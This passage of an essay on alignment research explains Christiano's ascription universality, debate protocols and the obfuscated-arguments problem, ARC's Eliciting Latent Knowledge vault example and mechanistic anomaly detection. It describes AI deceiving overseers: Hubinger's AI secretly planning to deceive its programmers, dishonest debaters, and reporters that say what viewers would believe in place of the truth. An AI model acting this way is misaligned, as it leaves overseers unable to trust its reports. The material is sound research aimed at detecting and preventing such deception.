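The word "reasonable" is a bigger problem, and Christiano calls it the main source of informality in the definition. His rule of thumb is that the ascription shouldn't do the hard reasoning itself. The Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a program that answers "yes" to every question, including whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. It would be unreasonable to ascribe that belief to the program. The rule is harder to apply to a procedure that reads Alice's mood from the atoms in her brain, which would have to include a great deal of neuroscience. One could say that the procedure only reads out what the simulation has computed, or that it does most of the reasoning itself, and the rule doesn't decide between these.

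### When one set of beliefs dominates another

"Better informed" can't mean "closer to the truth on every question". If Alice is smiling through her grief, someone who sees the smile may end up further from the truth than someone who never looked. Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the point of view of an observer. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to the computation. Then 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼² if

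𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer then expects the overseer's estimate to be. In other words, the observer goes by the overseer's estimate, whatever she learns about what the overseer and the computation believe.

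Let X be 1 if Alice is happy and 0 if she isn't. The observer learns that the overseer's estimate is 0.2 and that the belief ascribed to the world model is 0.9. The right side is then 0.2, so dominance requires the observer to settle on 0.2 as well. If the observer instead settles on 0.5 because of the model's 0.9, she thinks the model contains information the overseer missed.

An overseer can be well calibrated and still fail this test. Suppose that it sees only Alice's face. Out of 100 days on which she frowns at noon, she is happy on 20, so the overseer says 0.2 every time. The world model also represents what she is reading:

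| Days | Overseer's estimate | Belief ascribed to the model | Days on which Alice is happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 11 |

If the observer knows this record and hears only the overseer's estimate, she adopts that estimate. If she also hears that the model's estimate is 0.9, hers rises to 0.9, and the equation fails. To dominate the model, the overseer would have to learn about the reading and give 0.9 and 0.12 itself.

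The overseer doesn't have to copy the model, though. Suppose another model outputs 0.9 whenever Alice smiles, and the overseer knows that today she is smiling for a photographer. Then the observer should keep the overseer's estimate of 0.2.

A "nice" Φ is roughly one that is simple to state and concerns only finitely many of the estimates. Christiano adds this restriction because paradoxes can arise when X depends on the overseer's own beliefs, and he isn't certain it is the right condition.

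The definition is relative to the observer, which causes trouble when the observer knows something that the overseer doesn't. A commenter gave the example of a random number that the observer has just thought of. No overseer could estimate it as well as she can, so no overseer dominates anything from her point of view. The commenter suggested requiring only that Φ add nothing to what she learns from the overseer's estimate of X:

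𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Christiano replied with a counterexample. Suppose the observer is thinking of either Alice or Ben, and X is 1 if that person is happy and 0 if not. The overseer knows that Alice is happy and Ben isn't, but not which of them the observer has in mind, so it estimates X at 0.5. If Φ includes the overseer's beliefs about each of them, the observer can work out X exactly. The new condition fails even though the overseer knows everything the model knows about both people.

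From Christiano's point of view, a debate with another judge can't be universal unless he believes the judge knows everything he knows. He accepts that a company's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well while the users, who have different beliefs, disagree. He would prefer a definition based on justified belief that didn't depend on an observer, but notes that philosophers have long worked on justified belief without producing a definition that would work here.

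Another worry is that dominance depends only on what the observer expects. Christiano responds that if A is universal and C plans to trick it, the observer doesn't expect the trick to work. In his example, C proposes a computer design with a hidden weakness that an attacker could exploit. If the observer has reason to think the attack would work, A knows about the weakness too. C might still succeed by luck, if its plan relies on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true.

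### Universal overseers

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated than it is. Christiano therefore lets the overseer depend on the computation C, written A[C]. A family of overseers is *ascription universal* if, for every C, A[C] dominates all beliefs that a reasonable procedure ascribes to C. Ideally, A[C] would be only slightly more powerful than C.

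In the *idealised* version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. For example, a perfectly played debate of a certain length might dominate every computation below a certain complexity. Perfect play helps a lot because the debaters find the best arguments, however hard they are to find. The *practical* version doesn't assume perfect play, and it lets A[C] use C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, developers could train the debaters alongside it and let them read its weights and internal activity. Christiano didn't expect any practical version to be universal unless the matching idealised one was. He also thought that none of his candidates was plausibly universal without an additional mechanism.

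The choice of C matters too. Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, imagines an AI that secretly plans to deceive its programmers, then replaces it with a lookup table of what it would have said in every situation. The table does no planning, so there may be no hidden belief to ascribe to it, but its outputs are just as deceptive. No one will build a table that size, but developers often train a small network to copy a large one. A fast world model that copied a dishonest large one might predict that Alice will be happy in whichever futures the large model favoured, and nothing inside the fast model would show why.

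Christiano agreed with Hubinger that the table itself is easy to dominate and that C should be the process that produced it. The overseer then has to know what every system involved in the training knew. Hubinger points out that tools that make a finished model fully transparent might not be enough for that.

### Why the utility function must know what the model knows

Christiano applied universality to planners with learned world models in a post that the Alignment Newsletter summarised in January 2020. Designers would use amplification or HCH to learn both the world model and the utility function, then plan with an ordinary search algorithm. Universality would help them reject a world model with hostile aims, because a universal overseer would know any aims the model knows it has. The utility function would still have to extract the relevant facts from the model. The summary briefly argues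 that this requires universality, because any fact the model knows may affect how good an outcome is, so the utility function needs to know it too.

Suppose a plan gives Alice a birthday cake. The model represents the walnuts in the cake and her allergy to them, because it needs both to predict the evening. An overseer that knows only about the cake might score the plan at 0.9, while an observer who learned what the model represents would score it at 0.1. A planner that searches for high scores is especially likely to find plans that the overseer overrates in this way. The overseer doesn't need to know facts that make no difference to utility, but it is hard to tell in advance which facts those are, because a fact such as the wind speed at sea becomes relevant if Alice goes sailing.

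The reverse argument comes from Christiano's work on overseeing a trained agent, which the newsletter also summarises. Let U(a) be the true utility of plan a, and let the planner score each plan by the overseer's estimate, 𝔼¹[U(a)]. Suppose that it chooses a₁ over a₂, and let Φ be the fact that a₁ has the higher score. If the overseer is universal, then

𝔼[U(a₁) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[U(a₁)] | Φ] > 𝔼[𝔼¹[U(a₂)] | Φ] = 𝔼[U(a₂) | Φ]

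The two equalities follow from dominance and the inequality from Φ. The observer therefore expects the chosen plan to be better.

The same reasoning applies to a plan chosen from thousands, since Φ can be the fact that it scored highest. From the observer's point of view, a harder search doesn't inflate the winning score. Bakshi and Bose's learned scorers fell far short of this standard, because harder searches found plans that the scorers overrated.

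### Whether a physics simulation knows that Alice is happy

The argument for sufficiency works only if the overseer's estimate of U draws on everything relevant in the model. Universality might guarantee this if a detailed physics simulation "knows" whether people are happy. The Alignment Newsletter notes that the guarantee depends on what "know" means, which nobody had worked out, and on what kind of universality is achievable.

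If a simulation knows everything that its state carries information about, as a fuel gauge carries information about the fuel in a tank, then it knows that Alice is happy, and a universal overseer must know it too. But by this standard the simulation also knows what is written in every closed book in the room and everything Alice has forgotten but could still recall. An overseer would have to be able to work all of this out from the positions of atoms.

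If the simulation knows only the facts it uses directly in its predictions, it has no beliefs about Alice's mood, because it only moves each atom according to the forces on it. An overseer could then dominate it without knowing whether she is happy. Such an overseer would be easier to build, but the utility function would lack a fact it depends on. Christiano assumes the broader meaning of "knows" for the sake of argument. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he later founded, proposed more explicit criteria for what a model knows.

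Even if the simulation contains the fact, the overseer has to report it in plain English, and the simulation doesn't represent it that way. In the newsletter, Shah was unsure whether this would work. He also pointed out that the definition of universality doesn't rule out arguments that are convincing but wrong. If a debater could persuade the observer of anything, the observer would trust the debate's outcome over every other source, and the debate would count as universal.

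Christiano's main safeguard against this is to restrict the people in HCH or debate to a small range of inputs on which they behave sensibly. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot of material at once. For instance, someone who reads a few sentences at a time might never notice that Alice's letters have become sadder over the years. The restricted overseer would then know less than an ordinary observer and wouldn't be universal from her point of view.

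### Alice and Bob in a room of atoms

*Towards formalizing universality* describes how an overseer might learn about people from a simulation of atoms. A search program tries simple programs until one, f, answers past questions correctly, and then uses f to answer new questions. The overseer can see the past questions and answers.

If f reasons in human terms, the overseer's task is fairly easy. For example, f might use the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The overseer can follow f's deductions and check that its rules make the past answers likely, which by Bayes' theorem is evidence that the rules are true. The overseer can then apply the rules to new questions and reach the same conclusions as f.

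Now suppose f answers each question by simulating a room, atom by atom, and that Alice and Bob are in the room. The overseer can confirm the physics in the same way, but it learns only where the atoms will be. To learn about Alice and Bob, it has to search for a bridging hypothesis, such as "Alice is content when these cells in her brain are active". Christiano suggests two kinds of evidence for such a hypothesis. It may explain facts about people that the physics alone does not, such as what Alice said when someone asked how she was. It may also make the simulation agree with what people already know. For example, a hypothesis that implies Alice is content while she runs from a fire is probably wrong.

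Some invented numbers show how the first kind of evidence might accumulate. Suppose that the rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, and that it gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer it predicts each time someone asks Alice whether she is content. It is right 95% of the time. The rival hypothesis is that the atoms have no connection with her answers, so each answer is a coin toss. On average, each answer favours the rule by

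0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.5) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.5) ≈ 0.71 bits

A simplicity prior starts the rule 1,000 bits behind, so it catches up after about 1,400 answers. After another hundred, it has an overwhelming lead of about 71 bits.

Every other rule that predicts the answers equally well gains just as much. A rule that reads what Alice is about to say would do at least as well as one that reads how she feels, and could be shorter. The two rules give different results when she lies, and the overseer would need other evidence about those cases.

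The search could also take a lot of computation. Christiano hopes that it isn't much harder than the original search for the physics, because f had to explain many high-level facts to be selected and so must already contain part of the link between atoms and people. This is plausible when the past questions were about people, since f then has to turn a question about Bob into an arrangement of atoms and turn the result back into an answer. A world model that learns only from video, such as V-JEPA 2, has no such step. Its training connects its internal numbers to images, and an overseer would have to find the connection to moods without help from the training.

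A learned model may not resemble physics or human reasoning. Christiano imagines a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers, subject to many constraints. Among the tables that satisfy them, it picks the one with the highest determinant and reads off the number in the top left corner. The rows are unlabeled. But suppose each row stands for a statement about the world, and each entry is the probability that its row's statement and its column's statement are both true. Many of the constraints then make sense. For instance, if statements 3 and 5 together imply statement 8, then "3 and 5" can't be more probable than "3 and 8", and the program imposes that constraint.

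A Bayesian could accept that the program predicts well and treat the match between the constraints and the meanings as a separate fact. Or it could suppose that the world tends to be the way such tables describe. This hypothesis explains both why the constraints fit and why the predictions succeed, so it may be simpler overall. If it is, the Bayesian comes to trust the other rows too, including any about Alice.

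Christiano called this speculative, partly because he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covers such cases. He was more worried about opaque programs that simply work than about programs that design other programs. If a program f designs a program g, an overseer who understands the reasoning in f that supports using g can trust g for the same reason.

### What debate can bring out

More recent work partly answers whether debate could be universal. In 2020, Beth Barnes described an obstacle called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument that everyone knows is wrong but nobody can refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number has factors, but not what they are.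 The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute this, the opponent has to pick an interval that contains one, which amounts to factoring the number and could take far too long.

A debate about people could go the same way. Suppose a debater claims that nobody in a simulated city is in agony, and divides the city into districts. The opponent may be sure from the number of ambulance calls that someone is in agony, but not know where. The debate would then fail to reveal a fact that the simulation contains.

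*Doubly-efficient debate*, an earlier proposal, requires one debater to write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version in which the opponent can stop the debate at a disputed step and have the verifier settle it. The verifier does little work, but the full argument has to exist, and it could be enormous if it starts from atoms.

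Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid both problems for some claims. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover earns a reward only by correctly saying that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If a false argument has one error among its q subclaims and neither AI can find it, the estimator gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being wrong, so the prover can gain very little.

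The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat a true argument if a small doubt about each subclaim casts serious doubt on the conclusion. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and corrected it, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.)

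*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose both sides agree that Alice is happy if most of 99 signs indicate it, and the proposer claims that 66 do. If she isn't happy by this rule, at most 49 signs indicate happiness, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A challenger who checks one of the 66 at random then has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of picking a false one. If the proposer had claimed only 50 signs, a single false claim could have changed the result, and the chance of picking it would be 1 in 50. The challenger may object to an argument this delicate, and the proposer then loses.

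The measure of delicacy, ρ, is the inverse of this chance, so it is just under 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. The signs may need arguments of their own, so the debate can continue through several levels until a human judges a single point. With a limit of ρ = 4 and five levels, the challenger catches a false claim in at least one of every 4⁵ = 1,024 debates on average. About 4,700 debates would give the challenger a 99% chance of catching it, whereas judging the full tree would mean judging about 9.5 billion points.

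The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Under the 2026 protocol, honesty is also each AI's best policy on every question, whatever the other AI does. The 2025 guarantee held only on average over many questions.

By these results, some facts about people are easier to establish in debate than others. If the proposer claims that two thirds of a town's 10,000 residents fare well, and the question is whether most do, ρ is about 4. But the claim that nobody in the town is in agony is false if even one resident is, so checking it person by person gives ρ = 10,000. Under a low limit on ρ, the proposer would lose even if the claim were true, unless there was another argument for it. A utility function that gave great weight to the worst-off person would depend on this kind of claim.

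Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that errs with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgments, where d is the number of levels. For the town, a checker that is right 99% of the time would need at least 9,800 judgments. This limit wouldn't apply to a challenger that already knew which resident was in agony. In Christiano's practical version, the debaters can read the model's weights and activity, so they might sometimes know this.

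Both protocols also assume that everyone has agreed beforehand on how the answers to the subclaims settle the main claim. In the example, the rule is that Alice is happy if most of the 99 signs suggest she is. That rule is itself a bridging hypothesis, and the theorems about debate assume it.

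## Translating a physics-level model into human terms, from 2021

Developers might train a network to find a bridging hypothesis instead of writing one by hand. They would attach a question-answering part to the world model, reward it for correct answers in cases that people can judge, and then rely on it in cases that people can't. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to do this that would work for any world model. They granted that debate and amplification might work as well as their inventors hoped, but still found a counterexample to every method they tried.

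### The vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It plans much like Christiano's 2018 benchmark system. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people. A plan that puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera therefore looks as good as one that keeps a thief out.

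Extra cameras would help for a while, but the designers would have to keep adding sensors as their own system searched for ways to get past the existing ones.

The predictor must take the photograph into account to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. Information about the photograph is *latent knowledge*, which a model uses to make predictions but does not include in its output. Christiano and colleagues propose training a *reporter*, an added part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training cases come from a weak AI whose actions people can follow, so people know the right answers. The researchers hope the reporter will still answer correctly when people can no longer check.

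### Two reporters with the same training record

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor uses a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Given the early footage and the actions, the predictor calculates the probability of each value of every other variable, including the later footage. The people who supply the training answers have their own Bayes net, with different variables.

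For example, the predictor might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. People might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with the values "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "abroad". A *direct translator* finds the points where the predictor places the diamond and sets the human variable to match. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that.

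| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes it | A diamond with tape around it | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect false signal and takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |

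The perfect false signal can't appear in the training set with the right answer, because nobody would know that answer. In all the other cases the two reporters agree. If people make mistakes in their training answers, the human simulator even does better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

The two reporters are rival extraction functions, like the outline and breath functions in the house with the stove. The rival in that example arose from which states someone happened to record, whereas this one comes from the training method itself, because people produced the training answers by looking at footage and the human simulator imitates that process. Its output would be that Alice is happy in every future where a viewer would think so, so a planner that relied on it would not favor futures in which she is happy over those in which she only looks happy.

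Christiano and colleagues test each training method through a game. A "builder" proposes the method, and a "breaker" describes a possible predictor for which it could produce a bad reporter. One such case is enough to reject the method, even if the predictor is unlikely, because the researchers want a method that works however a network makes its predictions. A rejected method might still work on the networks that developers actually train.

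### Harder training questions

The builder could start by getting better answers. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the footage herself. The camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, and a viewer who checks only a few others sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this viewer gives a wrong answer. But a reporter that imitates a tireless viewer, who checks all hundred flaws, answers correctly. It fails only later, when the AI finds an attack based on physics that no human knows.

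AI assistants could teach people the model's physics, but this might take too much computation. Training may find useful patterns with much less computation than it takes to explain them. For instance, training a network to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation than training one only to predict the folded shape. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the computation the original system needs, since competing developers would be tempted to skip a method that adds a lot.

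The builder could also search for the changes to a person's own Bayes net that would most improve her predictions. However, the best net may have no variable for diamonds or thieves, in which case she would have an excellent model of the world but no way to find the diamond in it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that runs our universe, together with a display that shows us walking around in it. People might recognise the right match between the program and everyday objects within a few years, even if discovering the program's rules would have taken them tens of thousands of years. But nobody has described what they would check to recognise the match.

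### Counting the people in a room

Since the training answers may never distinguish the two reporters, the builder can look at how they work and add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

error on the training answers + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have an error of zero, so the one with the lower penalty wins.

A penalty on complexity seems promising because a human simulator has to model how people interpret what they see, whereas a direct translator needs only a rule for each concept in the question. The breaker's counterexample is a predictor that represents low-level physics, paired with a reporter that has to count the people in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator can identify people as bodies of the right shape that move in the right ways. If it represents molecules, the translator also needs rules for finding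 bodies among them. Representing atoms adds another set of rules, and representing fields adds one more. The human simulator uses only the footage, which is the same in every case, so it doesn't become more complex.

With invented lengths, in bits, the comparison might go like this:

| The predictor represents | Rules added | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
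| Rigid bodies | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| Molecules | 300,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| Atoms | 350,000 | 850,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| Fields | 400,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,000,000 | Human simulator |

The penalty works until the predictor represents the world as fields, and then it favours the wrong reporter. With a smaller human model, the penalty would fail sooner. If 600,000 bits were enough to simulate a viewer, for example, it would already fail when the predictor represents the world as atoms.

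In real physics the added rules may be short, since one definition of a molecule covers all the molecules of that kind in the room. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example isn't realistic and that physics has a limited number of layers. They also think that if a model differed from ours in this tidy way, people would have an unusually good chance of finding the translation. They worry more about networks whose internal workings differ from human concepts without being higher-level or lower-level. No one knows how long the translation would be for such a network.

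A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the translator must check one in every thousand. It then makes ten billion checks, and a human simulator that answers in one billion steps is faster. But the translator can reuse the many difficult inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to work out from scratch what the footage implies. If some training questions required enough of this work, the translator would be faster however large the predictor was. Christiano and colleagues found this more hopeful than their earlier ideas, but they had no set of questions that would give the translator this advantage. An encrypted message, for example, would be too hard for both the translator and the human simulator.

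### Answering before the film ends

The predictor computes the footage last, so the builder can let the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read and penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them. A direct translator can answer "No" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. A human simulator needs the footage, because the thief's fake screen might rip later.

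The breaker imagines a careful thief who first rigs the camera so that no viewer will ever suspect anything, and takes the diamond only if that succeeds. Suppose the predictor computes the result of the rigging at step 40, the result of the theft at step 60 and the footage at step 100. The translator can answer at step 60, but a bad reporter can stop as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. It therefore answers "Yes" at step 40 and receives a smaller penalty. Someone who resolves to look cheerful at dinner whatever happens would cause the same error, because the guests' beliefs about her are settled before her feelings are.

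### Three rules and millions of cells

A direct translator is specific to one predictor, so its answers turn into gibberish if someone rearranges that predictor's variables. A human simulator, however, works with any predictor whose footage it can read. The builder can therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors.

To get around this, a human simulator can include a description of the predictor it is meant to work with, check whether it has that predictor, and answer nonsense if it doesn't. The only added penalty is for the length of that description. The breaker therefore needs a predictor that is short to describe but has so many parts that translating it incurs a large penalty.

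Christiano and colleagues work out an example in the Game of Life. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor assigns a probability to each of many possible histories of the whole grid and discards those that conflict with its observations. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They have learned to recognise objects from these counts, such as D, which adds 5 to the count and moves diagonally, and A, which adds 4 and stays still.

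The direct translator determines whether there is a D at a certain place at step 30 by adding up the probabilities of all histories in which the right five cells are alive there. The human simulator instead extracts the counts and works out what an observer would infer from them.

For a D, the translator stores only five cells. If the familiar objects were spaceships of a million cells, it would have to store each pattern in full and compare it with the grid cell by cell. The observers' knowledge of a spaceship, such as its speed and what it turns into when it hits something, would grow much more slowly with the spaceship's size. For large enough objects, the human simulator is both shorter and faster, and a copy of the three rules adds almost nothing to its length.

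A predictor of our own world would also need information about the world's initial state, including that rooms tend to contain people and how those people think, so its description would be much longer than three rules. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because a human simulator also contains a description of how people think, which could shorten the predictor's description just as much as a translator would. They say the question isn't completely settled.

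### Stories that fit together

People could also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose reading one memory address over and over, which looks harmless, can corrupt the camera. After such reads, the predictor assigns a 49% chance that someone has tampered with the camera and a 1% chance that the vault stopped the thief, so the footage shows a diamond about half the time. A viewer who doesn't know the trick gives each explanation a 1% chance.

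When the diamond appears, a human simulator therefore divides its belief evenly between tampering and a safe diamond. On average it gives tampering a probability of 25% and a safe diamond 25%, but it gives almost none to both, whereas unrelated events with those probabilities would occur together about 6% of the time. A direct translator gives 49% and 1%, with about 0.5% for both, as expected if the events were unrelated. The builder can therefore penalise the negative correlation in the human simulator's answers.

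A cheating reporter could adjust its answers to remove the pattern. This would require information about where people's expectations are wrong, but the reporter might not need the whole predictor to get it. If the human net has N variables and the predictor has 10¹² × N, a model with 2N variables might be enough to identify the same errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues called this argument far from conclusive and thought that some consistency check might still work.

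De Blanc's translation between an agent's old and new models seems to fail in a similar way. His criterion favours translations that make the two models' predictions match. If a thief has rigged the camera perfectly, the state in the human's model that best predicts the footage is "the diamond is safe", so the criterion favours translating to that state.

ARC then offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexample that defeats them. One group of proposals rewarded reporters for giving different answers for the same footage, since a human simulator seemed unable to do this. But a human simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the footage.

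Another group rewarded answers that helped a second AI work out the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could pass that AI coded messages in answers nobody can check, such as answers about what is happening on the far side of the moon.

Sam Marks suggested penalising sudden changes of answer. If a thief raises a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, it eventually goes up between two frames of film. The human simulator then switches from "stolen" to "safe" although almost nothing has changed in the vault, while the translator's answer stays the same. But if the predictor stores its information as sentences, inserting the word "not" reverses the meaning while barely changing the predictor's state, so an honest translator would also change its answers suddenly.

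### Seven signs that a model knew better

A counterexample counts only if the model knew its answer was wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no definition of knowledge, but they list seven features that together make a strong case that a model knew. The table applies them to an invented example in which Alice hosts a party two hours after her brother's death. A model trained on video and conversation predicts that she will smile until the guests leave and then weep. At nine o'clock someone asks the reporter whether Alice is happy, and it says yes.

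| Sign that the model knew a better answer | At the party | How the sign could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The question is clearly about something real | It is about how she feels at nine o'clock | It is about whether her life is going well, which depends on a theory of wellbeing |
| The two answers are very different | Happy, or grieving | Quite happy, or slightly less so |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | Grief often leads to tears | An implant has changed her brain, and nobody knows how grief would now show |
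| The model understands how people use the words, and would answer correctly where people can tell | It predicts conversations about moods, including imaginary ones | It has learned only from silent video |
| Good predictions depend on the fact | Her mood affects what she does after the party | Her mood never affects anything the model has to predict |
| Something in the computation reliably varies with the fact, and the model predicts better because of it | A pattern of activity rises with her grief and leads to the prediction of tears | The pattern rises before any tears, including those from chopping onions |
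| In this case, that same feature makes the predictions better than they would be if the wrong answer were true | The model predicts that she will weep, and she does | She hides her grief so well that the footage of a happy Alice would be the same |

All seven signs are present at the party, so the reporter has clearly failed. If the question is about wellbeing instead of feeling, the first sign is missing whenever the theories disagree. The fourth is missing if the model was trained only on video, such as V-JEPA 2, and the seventh is missing if the grief is perfectly hidden.

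The missing signs don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because Christiano and colleagues offer such signs as evidence of knowledge, not as requirements for it. But their absence means that a training method could have no clear counterexample and still fail to inform a planner about grief that people never show. ARC accepted this kind of limit by restricting itself to plain questions with unambiguous answers.

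An atom-by-atom simulation of the party is harder to judge. The pattern of atoms in Alice's simulated brain varies with her grief, and the simulation predicts her tears correctly because of that pattern. It therefore shows the sixth sign if a pattern spread over trillions of atoms counts as a feature of the computation, but it is unclear from the list whether it does. The simulation hasn't learned a language, but someone could add a guest who asks Alice how she is and see what the simulated Alice answers.

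By these standards, some of the information in the simulation's state doesn't count as knowledge. The text of a closed book doesn't affect the footage if nobody ever reads it, so the signs of knowledge that concern prediction are missing. Alice's grief, by contrast, affects the footage as soon as the guests leave.

### The usual reason for a smile

By late 2022 ARC was working almost entirely on another idea from the same document, explaining the patterns in a predictor's outputs. Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how this might protect the diamond. The designers collect cases in which the diamond stayed in place and look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why the predicted footage shows it there. With a physics-like predictor, the explanation might be that light keeps bouncing off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. They then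 check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted footage of a new plan.

The usual explanation for an unchanged picture is that nothing much disturbed the diamond's atoms. That explanation fails if a thief has swapped the diamond for a glass copy between two frames, because the picture then stays the same because the thief chose a copy that matches. Even an atom-for-atom replica would raise the alarm, since swapping it in would still disturb the atoms. The designers never have to define "diamond" in the predictor's terms.

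ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a small example, though its real target is safe, happy people. Scientists watch two cells, A and B, that lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is alive on 0.1% of steps. If the cells were unrelated, A would be alive and B would be alive exactly 100 steps later 0.0001% of the time. This happens 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing what it looks like. They train a model to predict the readings, which it does by simulating the whole grid.

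Next the scientists look for an explanation of the coincidence inside the model. If they treat all the cells as independent, they predict no link between A and B. But a random starting grid has about a 0.004% chance of containing a certain five-cell pattern at a given place. The pattern moves one square diagonally every four steps, so if nothing gets in its way, it passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. From this crude argument, they predict a rate of about 0.004%, forty times the rate for unrelated cells. To test a new case, they check whether the five cells appeared and the path was clear.

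A full explanation would also include rarer causes, and perhaps machines built to imitate a glider. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the link between A and B in the training data, and the scientists accept any part of the explanation that covers at least 99.9%. A part that includes gliders but not imitations then qualifies. The detector flags a new case as suspicious if any qualifying part fails to account for it, so it will flag every imitation, along with some real gliders.

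False alarms are a bigger problem when an AI does something new and good. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever defence and a fake diamond are equally unusual reasons for the diamond to look safe. Similarly, a new treatment for depression would make Alice smile for a reason absent from the training data.

ARC suggests using several signals and looking for the latest cause they share. When the vault stops a thief, the camera and the pressure plate under the diamond both give normal readings because the diamond is there. A thief who tampers with them has to tamper with each separately, so the only cause they share comes earlier. For Alice the signals might be her laughter, her sleep and what she tells a friend. ARC hoped to make this precise but set it aside until it had a better account of explanation.

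### ARC's work in 2026

That account is still missing. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer writes that he can't begin to say how anomaly detection would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. The work is "mostly on the back burner". Others have tried simpler detectors on language models, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) found them not yet ready for high-stakes use. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor thought the original problem made philosophical sense but found it hard to turn into experiments on current models.

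ARC now focuses on predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method of this kind does at least as well on average as running the network on random inputs. The method must not rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

Winer illustrates this rule by estimating how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 530 do. A sampler estimates 53% for the whole range. A method that follows ARC's rule starts from a reason to expect 50%, counts the 30 cases above that expectation, and still expects 50% for the unchecked numbers, so its overall estimate stays extremely close to 50%.

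The rule matters for safety because a network might behave well on every input anyone tries but disastrously on one in a trillion. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies the approach to simple layered networks. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how the statistics of the activity change from one layer to the next. The guarantee holds on average over randomly chosen weights, as the layers become very wide. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms.

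Trained networks aren't random, and any information they contain about people is in the structure that training added. Winer hopes to record this structure as it forms, because in principle someone could scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its weights beyond what the network does. He admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate.

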